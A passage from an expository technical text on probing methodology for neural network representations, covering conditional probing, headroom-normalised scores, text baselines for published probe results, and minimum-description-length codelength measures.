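Suppose Y consists of two independent fair coin flips, a and b, so H(Y) is 2 bits. The baseline B reveals a, and the representation R reveals b. Each removes 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, so the gain is zero, even though R provides a bit that B lacks. The gain would also be zero if R were an exact copy of B and added nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues describe a linguistic version of the problem, in which a hypothetical representation encodes part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such cases are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would score lower than a probe on static word vectors. The gain would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the part of the answer that requires context.

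Their remedy is *conditional probing*. Researchers join B and R into one long vector, [B; R], and train a probe on it. They train a second probe on B joined to a vector of zeros, [B; 0], and subtract its score. The *conditional gain* is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The zeros are only a placeholder for R, and a probe on B alone would work equally well. Information that B has and R lacks no longer lowers R's score, because the joint probe can get it from B. In the example with two coin flips, the joint probe recovers both bits and the probe on B recovers one, so the conditional gain is 1 bit.

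If the score is negated log loss, the conditional gain estimates *conditional V-information*:

I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

The definition requires a version of optional ignorance for several inputs. For any function in V and any fixed value of some of its inputs, V must also contain a function that ignores those inputs and gives the same outputs as the original does at that value. Linear probes meet this condition too, but an MLP with a frozen random first layer doesn't, because that layer mixes B and R and training can't separate them again. The condition rules out negative values, as it does for ordinary V-information.

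A little algebra shows how the two gains are related. For the best probes in the family,

gain = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R) = I_V(R→Y | B) − I_V(B→Y | R).

The plain gain is therefore what R adds to B minus what B adds to R. It can't exceed the conditional gain, and the two are equal only if B adds nothing to R. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define two representations as functionally similar for a given target when both conditional terms are zero. A plain gain of zero requires only that the terms be equal, as in the coin example, where both are 1 bit.

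Hewitt and Liang had suggested that probes predict part of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second partly because word identity is easier to read from the first. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with conditional probing. They trained linear probes on English text, used ELMo's context-free word vectors as B, and reported the results in bits.

| Target | Gain, layer 1 | Gain, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
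|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On the 17 tags, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity seems to explain about half of the lead. These differences are not much larger than the measurement error. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional gain is lower than its plain gain, which could not happen with ideal probes, so errors of about 0.01 bits are likely.

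The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word embeddings. Between layers 4 and 12, the plain gain for the 17 tags falls by a fifth, from 0.219 bits to 0.175, while the conditional gain falls only from 0.226 to 0.219. Most of the information the upper layers lose is already in the word embeddings, and they keep almost all of the information that depends on context. For dependency labels, conditioning makes the decline smaller (0.873 to 0.784 bits instead of 0.841 to 0.722). For named entities and sentiment, it hardly changes the pattern across layers. ELMo (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) both use the words on either side of a token, whereas most current language models use only the words before it. The layer trends may therefore not hold in newer models, but subtraction can distort the results for any model.

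Conditional gain includes information that a probe can read only from the baseline and the representation together. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1. Let the baseline B be a, the representation R be the sum a + b, and the target be b. B alone carries no information about b. R determines b when the sum is 0 or 2, but not when it is 1, which happens half the time, so a logistic probe on R gets 0.5 bits. The plain gain is therefore 0.5 bits. A probe that sees both can subtract B from R and recover b every time, so the conditional gain is 1 bit, half of which is available only from B and R together.

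Whether R should get credit for the joint half depends on the claim. The full bit is the right answer if the claim is that R contains something B lacks, but it overstates how easy the network made b to read from R. The conditional gain also depends on the probe family. Suppose R is instead 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. B and R together still determine b, but no weighted sum of them reveals it, so the conditional gain is zero for a logistic probe and 1 bit for a suitable MLP. The joint probe also has more weights to train than a probe on B alone, so with few examples it can overfit and produce a negative conditional gain.

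### How much gain was possible?

Gains of very different sizes can be similar shares of the possible improvement. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on sequencing depth (how thoroughly the laboratory measured each cell) and partly on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells. On one human dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81 and depth alone gave 0.60, a gain of 0.21. On another, the scores were 0.57 and 0.13, a gain of 0.44, about twice as large. A score of about 0.97 was possible from the full input on both datasets, so the probe recovered 57% of the possible improvement over depth alone on the first and 52% on the second.

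Garg proposes reporting every probe score on such a scale. Write B for the simple inputs that the researcher declares in advance and X for the full input, which includes B. The *floor* is the best R² that any predictor can reach from B, and the *ceiling* is the best it can reach from X:

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|B)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

E[Var(Y|B)] is the average variance in Y that remains once B is known. The difference between ceiling and floor is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

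U_H = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

No probe on a representation computed from X can score above the true ceiling. The floor is the score a probe must exceed to give evidence of anything beyond B, but a probe can score below it because a representation can discard parts of B. For ideal probes, U_H is also a cautious measure. Dividing the conditional gain by the headroom gives a share at least as large, because the joint probe can use any part of B that R has lost.

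Headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose that Y depends on B and on a hidden quantity Z, which the network must infer from the rest of the input. Under *weak target sensitivity*, Y hardly depends on Z, so B already predicts it well and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Under *weak identification*, Y may depend strongly on Z, but the input reveals little about Z, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg proves a bound for each case. If Y changes by at most L for each unit of change in Z, then

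headroom ≤ L² · E[Var(Z|B)] / Var(Y).

If Y varies by at most M over the whole range of Z, then

headroom ≤ M² · I(X;Z|B) / (2 Var(Y)),

with the information measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

A small example shows both. Let Y = B + cZ, where B and Z are independent, normally distributed and have variance 1, and let the input contain B and a measurement of Z. If c = 1 and the measurement is exact, the floor is 0.5, the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.5. If c = 0.1 and the measurement is still exact, the floor rises to 0.99 and the headroom shrinks to 0.01. If c = 1 but the measurement has noise of variance 9, the floor stays at 0.5 and the ceiling drops to 0.55. A probe can gain at most 0.05 in either of the last two cases, however good the network is.

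Garg tested the scale on a task where the true floor and ceiling can be calculated. The task was meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Small transformers, with at most 794,000 parameters, received an estimate and its sampling variance σ² from each of 32 simulated studies and had to estimate the overall effect. The true effects also differed between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformers never saw. The right weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so a good estimate requires inferring something about τ² from the spread of the results. One probe predicted the logarithm of the studies' total weight, and another predicted τ². The floor used only the sampling variances.

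Garg then shifted the simulation towards noisier studies, in which sampling variance made up a median of 71% of total variance, up from 31%. The table gives the R² values for the largest transformer before and after the shift. The last two rows use linear probes for everything, including the floor and ceiling.

| | Total weight, before | Total weight, after | τ², before | τ², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
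| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom (U_H) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Conditional gain as a share of headroom | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

On unfamiliar data, the share recovered stayed level even though the probe scores fell, the conditional gains roughly halved, and the transformers' own prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest size. The ceilings fell by nearly as much as the headroom did, because the noisier studies contain less information about τ². The lower scores and gains therefore don't show that the representation broke down. Conditioning on the baseline can't detect the drop in the ceilings, because it removes overlap and leaves the scale unchanged.

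The same transformer recovers 78% of the headroom if the ceiling is the exact one, which no predictor can beat, and 95% if the ceiling is the score of the best linear probe on a list of features computed from the input. That probe scored only 0.63 before the shift. The ceiling should therefore be set as carefully as the baseline. Since a linear probe can do better on R than on X, a share calculated from a linear ceiling could exceed 100%. Estimated ceilings also tend to be too low, which inflates the share.

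### Published probes against a text floor

Some well-known claims about language models come from probe scores that weren't compared with a strong text baseline. Garg computed floors for several of them from n-grams of the input text, using the original training and test splits where these had been released. The true ceilings are unknown except in a fourth case, a model that plays the board game Othello, so Garg set the unknown ceilings to 1. This makes a positive U_H too low, but a stronger text baseline would raise the floor and lower U_H, so the shares are approximate.

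These floors also have a different meaning from the one in the simulation. The n-grams of a place name contain nearly everything in the name, so the baseline has about as much information as the input. But a baseline trained on a list of names and coordinates can only learn patterns from that list, such as which spellings are common in Wales. It can't learn the location of a town that isn't on the list. A language model's training text may have included facts about that town, so a gain over this floor can come from stored facts, computation or both.

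Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the locations of places and the dates of people, works and events. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each name or headline.

| Target | Text floor (R²) | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | U_H, 7B | U_H, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
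| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone accounts for half to two thirds of the raw scores for world and US places, but the probes recover most of what remains, so the claim holds at that scale. It doesn't hold for New York City, where the spelling baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score falls within that interval, and the smaller model's falls below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may just use such cues better. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test had already suggested this problem, since their probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

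Marks and Tegmark claimed in 2023 that language models have a linear direction for truth. On most of their datasets, the wording of a statement predicts its truth little better than chance. The exceptions are two datasets of statements about whether one number is larger or smaller than another. A text-only baseline reaches 99% and 97% accuracy on these, presumably because "X is larger than Y" is usually true when X is a large number. High probe scores within those two datasets are therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

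The transfer results are stronger evidence, because wording can't explain them in any obvious way. Probes trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations reached 97%, while a text classifier trained and tested the same way got 49%. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the probes got 96% and 99%, and the classifier got 50%.

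In another transfer test, subtraction makes a weak probe look strong. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scores 0%, because the cue it learned now points to the wrong answer every time. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scores 55%, so subtraction gives it a gain of 55 points even though it is only 5 points above chance. When a floor is far below chance, Garg compares the raw scores with chance instead of calculating U_H.

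Chen and colleagues (2024) make the third claim, that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal model of its user. Their probes read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. An n-gram classifier on the same conversations scores 92% to 98%, and all of those probe scores lie within its confidence intervals. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scored below the n-gram classifier on all four attributes. With so little headroom, U_H is erratic, ranging from −1.17 to 0.27 although no probe is more than about four points from its baseline.

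This result doesn't refute the claim, because the attributes show in the wording by design. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself wrote the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes. The text classifier also relied partly on the style of the model that wrote them. When Garg trained it on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% on the three attributes with data from both. A proper test would need conversations in which the users' wording doesn't reveal their attributes.

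### Stronger readers of the same input

A text floor only estimates what the input supports, and a better model may extract more from it. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, measured how much this matters for Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from running computer systems, such as response times and disk usage. They trained linear probes on Toto's activations to predict four labels. One baseline was a linear probe on six summary statistics of the last 64 observations. The other four were models trained from scratch on the full window of 1,024 observations. Three were neural networks, and the fourth was an ensemble of decision trees that used 15 features of the window. The scores are macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

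| Label | Probe on Toto | Six statistics | Strongest window model | Gain over six statistics | Gain over strongest window model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.766 | 0.409 | 0.633 | +0.357 | +0.133 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.498 | +0.198 | +0.047 |
| Domain (such as database) | 0.484 | 0.371 | 0.482 | +0.113 | +0.002 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.961 | −0.164 | −0.490 |

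The stronger baseline removes nearly two thirds of the gain for the sampling interval, three quarters for the type of measurement, and almost all of it for the domain. The first two gains remained positive in all five random splits of the data. The large negative gain for the number of series probably arises because the probe's input was an average over the series, which discards their number, while the neural networks had access to it.

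No single baseline was the strongest on every label. The network that did best on the sampling interval did worst of the four on the type of measurement (0.366), and a study that used only that network would have reported a gain of 0.179 there instead of 0.047. The decision trees did best on the type of measurement, although the neural networks received the whole window, which is enough to calculate the 15 features. The networks scored lower because they had to learn the useful features from 500 training series, so their scores understate what the window contains.

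Mavani and colleagues point out that the probe and the window models are different kinds of model. The window models are nonlinear and trained from scratch, while the probe is linear and uses a representation that Toto learned on other data. The remaining gains mean that, with this amount of data, a linear probe can predict the label from Toto's activations more easily than these models can learn to predict it from the window, not that the window lacks the information.

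A baseline can be too strong. The network computes its representations from the raw input, so a copy of the network followed by the probe is also an input baseline, and subtracting its score would reduce every gain to zero. A useful baseline includes everything the researcher does not want to credit to the network and leaves out the computation being studied.

### Baselines that miss part of the text

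When a model writes out its reasoning, the representation at the end depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt, so a baseline given only the prompt has less text to work with than the probe. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, close to the 0.631 of a TF-IDF classifier. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

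The second gain, 0.345, is about ten times the first. According to the appendix, the text classifier was trained on the input text, so it never saw the reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, the model may have written that it should stay silent, and a word-count classifier trained on the reasoning might have detected that as easily as the probe did. The gain supports Mendi and Bent's conclusion that the decision could not be recovered from the prompt alone, but it can't show that the activations contain anything about the decision that the written reasoning doesn't. Mendi and Bent raise this problem for probes of the model's stated reasons, warning that a late probe may recover text the model has just produced.

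The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and jumped only at the end. This could be because the model reaches its decision late or because it writes the decision down in the last few sentences. A classifier trained on the prompt and the reasoning up to each point would help distinguish these explanations.

Other studies from 2026 did give the baseline the same text. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), probes on Qwen3-8B predicted the current state of file locks while the model worked as an agent. The probes averaged 79% balanced accuracy, compared with 77% for a TF-IDF classifier on exactly the text the model had seen, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. A program that replayed the recorded operations was more accurate than both, so the text contained more information about the locks than the probes or the classifier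 extracted.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicted from the first step of a model's reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. The hidden state gave an AUC of 0.787, which was 0.197 higher than a TF-IDF classifier on the text of that step. TF-IDF ignores most of what a text means, so the paper goes too far when it interprets a positive difference as information that is present in the hidden state and absent from the text. The hidden state also reflects the question, whereas the TF-IDF classifier is given only the first step and can't estimate how hard the question was.

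An average gain can hide differences between classes. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared how well probes and word-count classifiers recognised the kind of operation a model was performing in the same stretches of reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models, but the word-count classifier was slightly ahead on one operation, breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

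*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) offers a stricter design for probes that predict later events in a story. Its text baselines end at the exact character where the activation was taken. They use embeddings from a separate trained model, with 3,072 dimensions to bring them closer in size to the activations. The data splits and probe-fitting procedure are the same for both. The activations count as better only if they beat both an embedding of the whole text so far and an average of embeddings of its parts. Even then, the paper claims an advantage only over these particular representations and probes. A trained embedding is much harder to beat than word counts, but using one as the baseline means treating knowledge the embedding model learned elsewhere as if it came from the text.

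Some baselines use the model's behaviour instead of its input. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a language model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a TF-IDF classifier, but only 0.033 higher (interval −0.074 to 0.141) than that of a classifier on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Adding the hidden states to a combination of predictors that didn't use activations, which amounts to a conditional gain, raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, and the interval for this gain just included zero. The combination without activations did worse than entropy alone (0.727), which suggests that 135 groups of problems were too few to combine the predictors well. Entropy is also a product of the network's computation, so a tie with it doesn't count against the claim that the network computes something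 beyond the text. But the tie does make the probe less useful as a detector, since entropy is easier to compute.

### Nested baselines

When no single baseline is obviously right, Garg recommends a nested sequence, in which each baseline includes everything in the previous one and adds something. The true floor then cannot fall from one baseline to the next, so the headroom cannot grow. Researchers should choose the sequence before they see the probe scores, and report every baseline in it.

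Garg's chemistry example uses TabPFN, a model for tabular data, after fine-tuning on a property of molecules. The probe's target is the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital. The first baseline contains the number of atoms of each element and the total charge, and gives a floor of 0.378. Later baselines add the molecule's rough shape, its overall separation of charge, and finally several other physical properties, which brings the floor to 0.391. The ceiling, which includes the detailed geometry, is 0.628, and the probe scores 0.555. The share of headroom recovered is 71% with the first baseline and 69% with the last, so the result hardly depends on which of these baselines is used.

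The observability study contains a short sequence of the same kind, because the decision trees' 15 features include the six summary statistics, although the model reading them changes too. For the domain label, Toto's gain is 0.113 over the summary statistics and 0.002 over the decision trees. Reporting only the first gain would suggest that the domain is easier to read from Toto than from the input, and would hide that this advantage almost disappears against the second baseline.

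## What does description length measure that accuracy does not?

Most of the scores so far describe a trained probe but don't measure how hard it was to train. Two representations can therefore have identical scores even if the probe for one needed a hundred labelled examples and the probe for the other needed a hundred thousand. Codelength measures this effort in bits. It comes from the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best explanation of a dataset is the one that provides its shortest description (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

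### Sending labels to someone without the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, brought the idea to probing with a story about a sender and a receiver. Alice has n representations and their labels. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe p, she could do it in

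L_p = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ)

bits, plus at most one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's total log loss. Without any probe, Alice can use the *uniform code*, which treats all K classes as equally likely and takes n log₂ K bits.

Bob doesn't have the probe, however, and can't train it without the labels. Alice's message must therefore also convey the probe, directly or indirectly, and the codelength includes the bits this takes. Researchers calculate how long the message would be without actually sending it.

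The obvious method, sending every weight as a 32-bit number and then the labels, takes far too many bits. The 65,552 parameters of the earlier 16-tag linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B would take about 2.1 million bits. The uniform code takes 4 bits per label, so for any dataset with fewer than about 524,000 labels, sending the parameters alone would take more bits than sending all the labels with the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, studied better codes for neural networks, and Voita and Titov adapted two of them to probes.

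### The variational code

The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as the task requires. Before any data arrive, Alice and Bob agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Alice then trains a distribution β over the weights instead of a single value for each. A wide β means that the exact value of the weight hardly matters. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)], with the weights θ drawn from β.

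The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Training minimises their sum, so the probe becomes more complex only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe.

The first term is a KL divergence by the *bits back* argument. Alice draws weights θ at random from β and sends them with a code based on the prior, which takes −log₂ α(θ) bits. Once Bob has the probe and the labels, he can work out β and recover the random bits Alice used to draw θ. She can use those bits to carry another message, so we subtract their length, −log₂ β(θ), from the total. The average net length is KL(β ‖ α).

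Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight must be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 3.3 bits to encode. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight whose β equals the prior takes 0 bits.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the training algorithm, the random seed and a series of block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. They then proceed as follows:

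1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels Bob has received so far. Their probes are identical because they use the same data, algorithm and seed.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block of labels, and Bob uses his copy to decode them.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

If pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

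L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | rⱼ),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Each probe encodes only labels that it has not trained on, so memorising earlier labels doesn't help unless it improves later predictions.

Take 800 binary labels, and compare a representation R with a baseline B:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Loss per label, R | Loss per label, B | Bits, R | Bits, B |
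|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 20 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 10 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | | | | 134 | 390 |

The uniform code would take 800 bits. If both probes reach perfect accuracy after training on all 800 labels, the accuracy gain is 0, but the codelength gain is 390 − 134 = 256 bits, or 0.32 bits per label. The probe on R needed far fewer labels to learn the same task.

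The size of the blocks affects the total. Here a probe trained on 400 labels encodes all of the last 400, although retraining it partway through could have improved it. Voita and Titov used eleven boundaries, from 0.1% to 100% of the data, each about twice the one before. A probe trained on half of their labels therefore encodes the other half, and early learning affects the total only if the early losses are large.

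### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a randomly assigned part-of-speech tag. They used ELMo representations of about 950,000 words and an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word embedding. Their variational method also prunes unneeded units from the probe. The last column gives how many inputs and hidden units remained from the initial 1,024–1,000–1,000.

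| Layer and task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) | Units after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, real tags | 93.7 | 163 | 173 | 406–33–49 |
| 0, random tags | 96.3 | 267 | 302 | 427–214–137 |
| 1, real tags | 97.5 | 85 | 96 | 664–55–35 |
| 1, random tags | 91.9 | 470 | 515 | 824–272–260 |
| 2, real tags | 97.3 | 103 | 115 | 750–75–41 |
| 2, random tags | 89.4 | 612 | 717 | 815–308–481 |

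At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer (267 kbits against 163). The probe must memorise the random tags word by word, whereas the real tags follow regularities, such as word endings, that a smaller probe can use. After pruning, the probe for the real tags has about 17,000 connections at layer 0, compared with about 127,000 for the random tags.

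The gain over word embeddings also looks larger in codelength than in accuracy. From layer 0 to layer 1, accuracy on real tags rises by 3.8 points, while the variational code shrinks by almost half. Voita and Titov also found large differences in codelength between trained and randomly initialised models.

Description length was more stable than accuracy across probe settings and random seeds. Voita and Titov repeated the layer-0 comparison with ten versions of the probe, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy depended on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38%. The codelengths of the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds.

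The variational and online codes agree in the table, as Voita and Titov conclude, but the agreement is weaker elsewhere in the paper. In a second set of experiments, the codes ranked ELMo's layers 1 and 2 differently on two of seven language tasks. For named entities, the variational code was shorter on layer 1 (27 kbits against 30), while the online code was slightly shorter on layer 2 (26 against 27). The same happened when the probe classified the relation between two words.

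Blier and Ollivier had found a much larger gap between the two codes when they trained whole networks to classify images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, their best variational code took 22.2 kbits and their best online code took 4.1 kbits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 89.0 and 45.3 kbits. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused this gap. A poor approximation can make a variational code long even if the task is easy, so the online code is usually the safer choice, and it also works with an ordinary probe.

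### How codelength relates to V-information

Let Lᵢ be the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on i − 1 labels. If Alice and Bob retrain after every label, the expected online codelength is L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ. Pimentel and Cotterell's curves plot the terms of this sum for a Bayesian reader, showing how its loss falls as its dataset grows.

No probe in the family V can have an expected loss below H_V(Y|R), the V-entropy. The codelength therefore splits into two parts:

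E[L_online] = n · H_V(Y|R) + Cₙ(R), where Cₙ(R) = Σ (Lᵢ − H_V(Y|R)) ≥ 0.

The first part is the codelength the labels would need if Bob already had the best probe in V. The second, Cₙ(R), is the extra codelength needed because the probe has to be learned. If the learning algorithm is *consistent*, meaning that its loss approaches H_V(Y|R) as the data grow, the extra codelength per label tends to zero and the total codelength per label tends to H_V(Y|R).

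Subtracting the codelength for R from the codelength for B gives

codelength gain = n · [I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y)] + [Cₙ(B) − Cₙ(R)].

The first bracket is the ordinary gain in V-information, and the second is the number of bits saved in learning. If both probes in the worked example eventually reach zero loss, the first bracket is zero and all 256 bits are saved in learning, a saving that neither accuracy nor V-information would measure.

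The number of extra bits needed for learning usually grows much more slowly than the dataset. In the simplest case, learning how often a biased coin lands heads, Grünwald and Roos give this number as ½ log₂ n plus a constant. The first term is about 5 bits for 800 tosses. Probes with thousands of weights need far more extra bits, and the ordinary gain may dominate only in very large datasets.

The split also changes how to interpret the control-task result. ELMo's layer 0 identifies the word, which determines the random tag, so the V-entropy of the random tags is close to zero for a sufficiently flexible probe. The real tags have higher V-entropy because they also depend on context. The random tags have the longer code because they are harder to learn. The trained probe already predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, so with enough additional text, the random tags would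 probably have the shorter code.

Researchers can't tell from a codelength gain alone which bracket it came from. They can find out by also reporting the final probe's held-out log loss, which estimates H_V.

### Which part of the online code is the probe?

The variational code has separate terms for the probe and the labels. The online code encodes only labels, so researchers have to estimate the probe's share of the code length. Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's log loss on its training labels from the total code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar estimate as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

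Finzi and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to estimate how much information a model has learned, but they call it heuristic. Both codelengths are upper bounds on the lengths of the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference need not bound the difference between those shortest lengths. In their experiments, the estimate was typically several times larger than one from a slower, more rigorous method, although the two correlated well.

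Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the subtraction gives an upper bound, on average, on the description length of the trained weights under the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces for the given inputs. The proof assumes that the trained model gives its training labels at least as high a probability as someone could who knew only the inputs, the training algorithm and the final weights. Yang and colleagues can't check this condition directly for real networks. It can fail if the model underfits, or if it memorises so thoroughly that the weights almost identify the labels. Memorisation is a particular concern in probing, where a probe often has more weights than training examples.

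Random labels show how much the reference point matters. Suppose 800 labels are fair coin flips, and a flexible probe memorises them all but still predicts new ones at 50–50. The online code takes 800 bits. The final probe's training loss is zero, so Voita and Titov's method assigns all 800 bits to the probe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's held-out loss instead:

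excess description length = L_online − n · (held-out loss of the final model).

Here that is 800 − 800 = 0, because the probe learned nothing that applies to new examples. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model a new capability or brings out one it already had. It also suits probing because a representation shouldn't get credit or blame for noise that the probe memorised. On average, the measure never exceeds the true learning cost Cₙ, because the final probe's expected loss is at least H_V(Y|R).

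### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

In the formula above, the ordinary gain grows in proportion to n and the learning cost usually doesn't, so the sign of a codelength gain can change as the dataset grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrate this with a task in which the input is a string of random bits and the label records whether the sum of a fixed, secret selection of those bits is odd or even. They compare the raw string with a single-bit representation, a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong.

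Suppose the string has 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that uses the copy needs 0.47 bits per label, even if it knows the error rate from the start. A probe that solves systems of equations can work out the secret selection from the raw strings. It needs 1 bit for each label that gives it a new equation and 0 bits for the rest, up to a total of 100 bits. The noisy copy gives the shorter code after 100 labels, at about 47 bits against 99, but the raw string gives the shorter code after 1,000 labels, at 100 bits against 469.

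Whitney and colleagues found the same effect with real representations when they repeated Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with different amounts of data. The losses and codelengths below are in nats, and the last two columns use Whitney and colleagues' proposed measures with a target loss of 0.1.

| Labels | Layer | Final loss | Codelength | Surplus description length | Labels needed |
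|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 0 | 0.75 | 885 | > 479 | > 461 |
| 461 | 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | > 529 | > 461 |
| 461 | 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | > 562 | > 461 |
| 474,838 | 0 | 0.17 | 92,403 | > 40,883 | > 474,838 |
| 474,838 | 1 | 0.08 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 474,838 | 2 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

Which representation has the shortest code can depend on the number of labels. With 461 labels, the word embeddings in layer 0 had the shortest code, and layer 1's gain over them was −125 nats. With 474,838 labels, layer 1's gain was about +39,800 nats. The ranking also changed on MNIST. With 60 examples, the shortest code came from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress the images. With 31,936 examples, it came from a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose code was less than half as long as the autoencoder's.

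Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε instead of the size of the dataset. *Surplus description length* adds up only the part of the loss that lies above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε), over an unlimited stream of labels.

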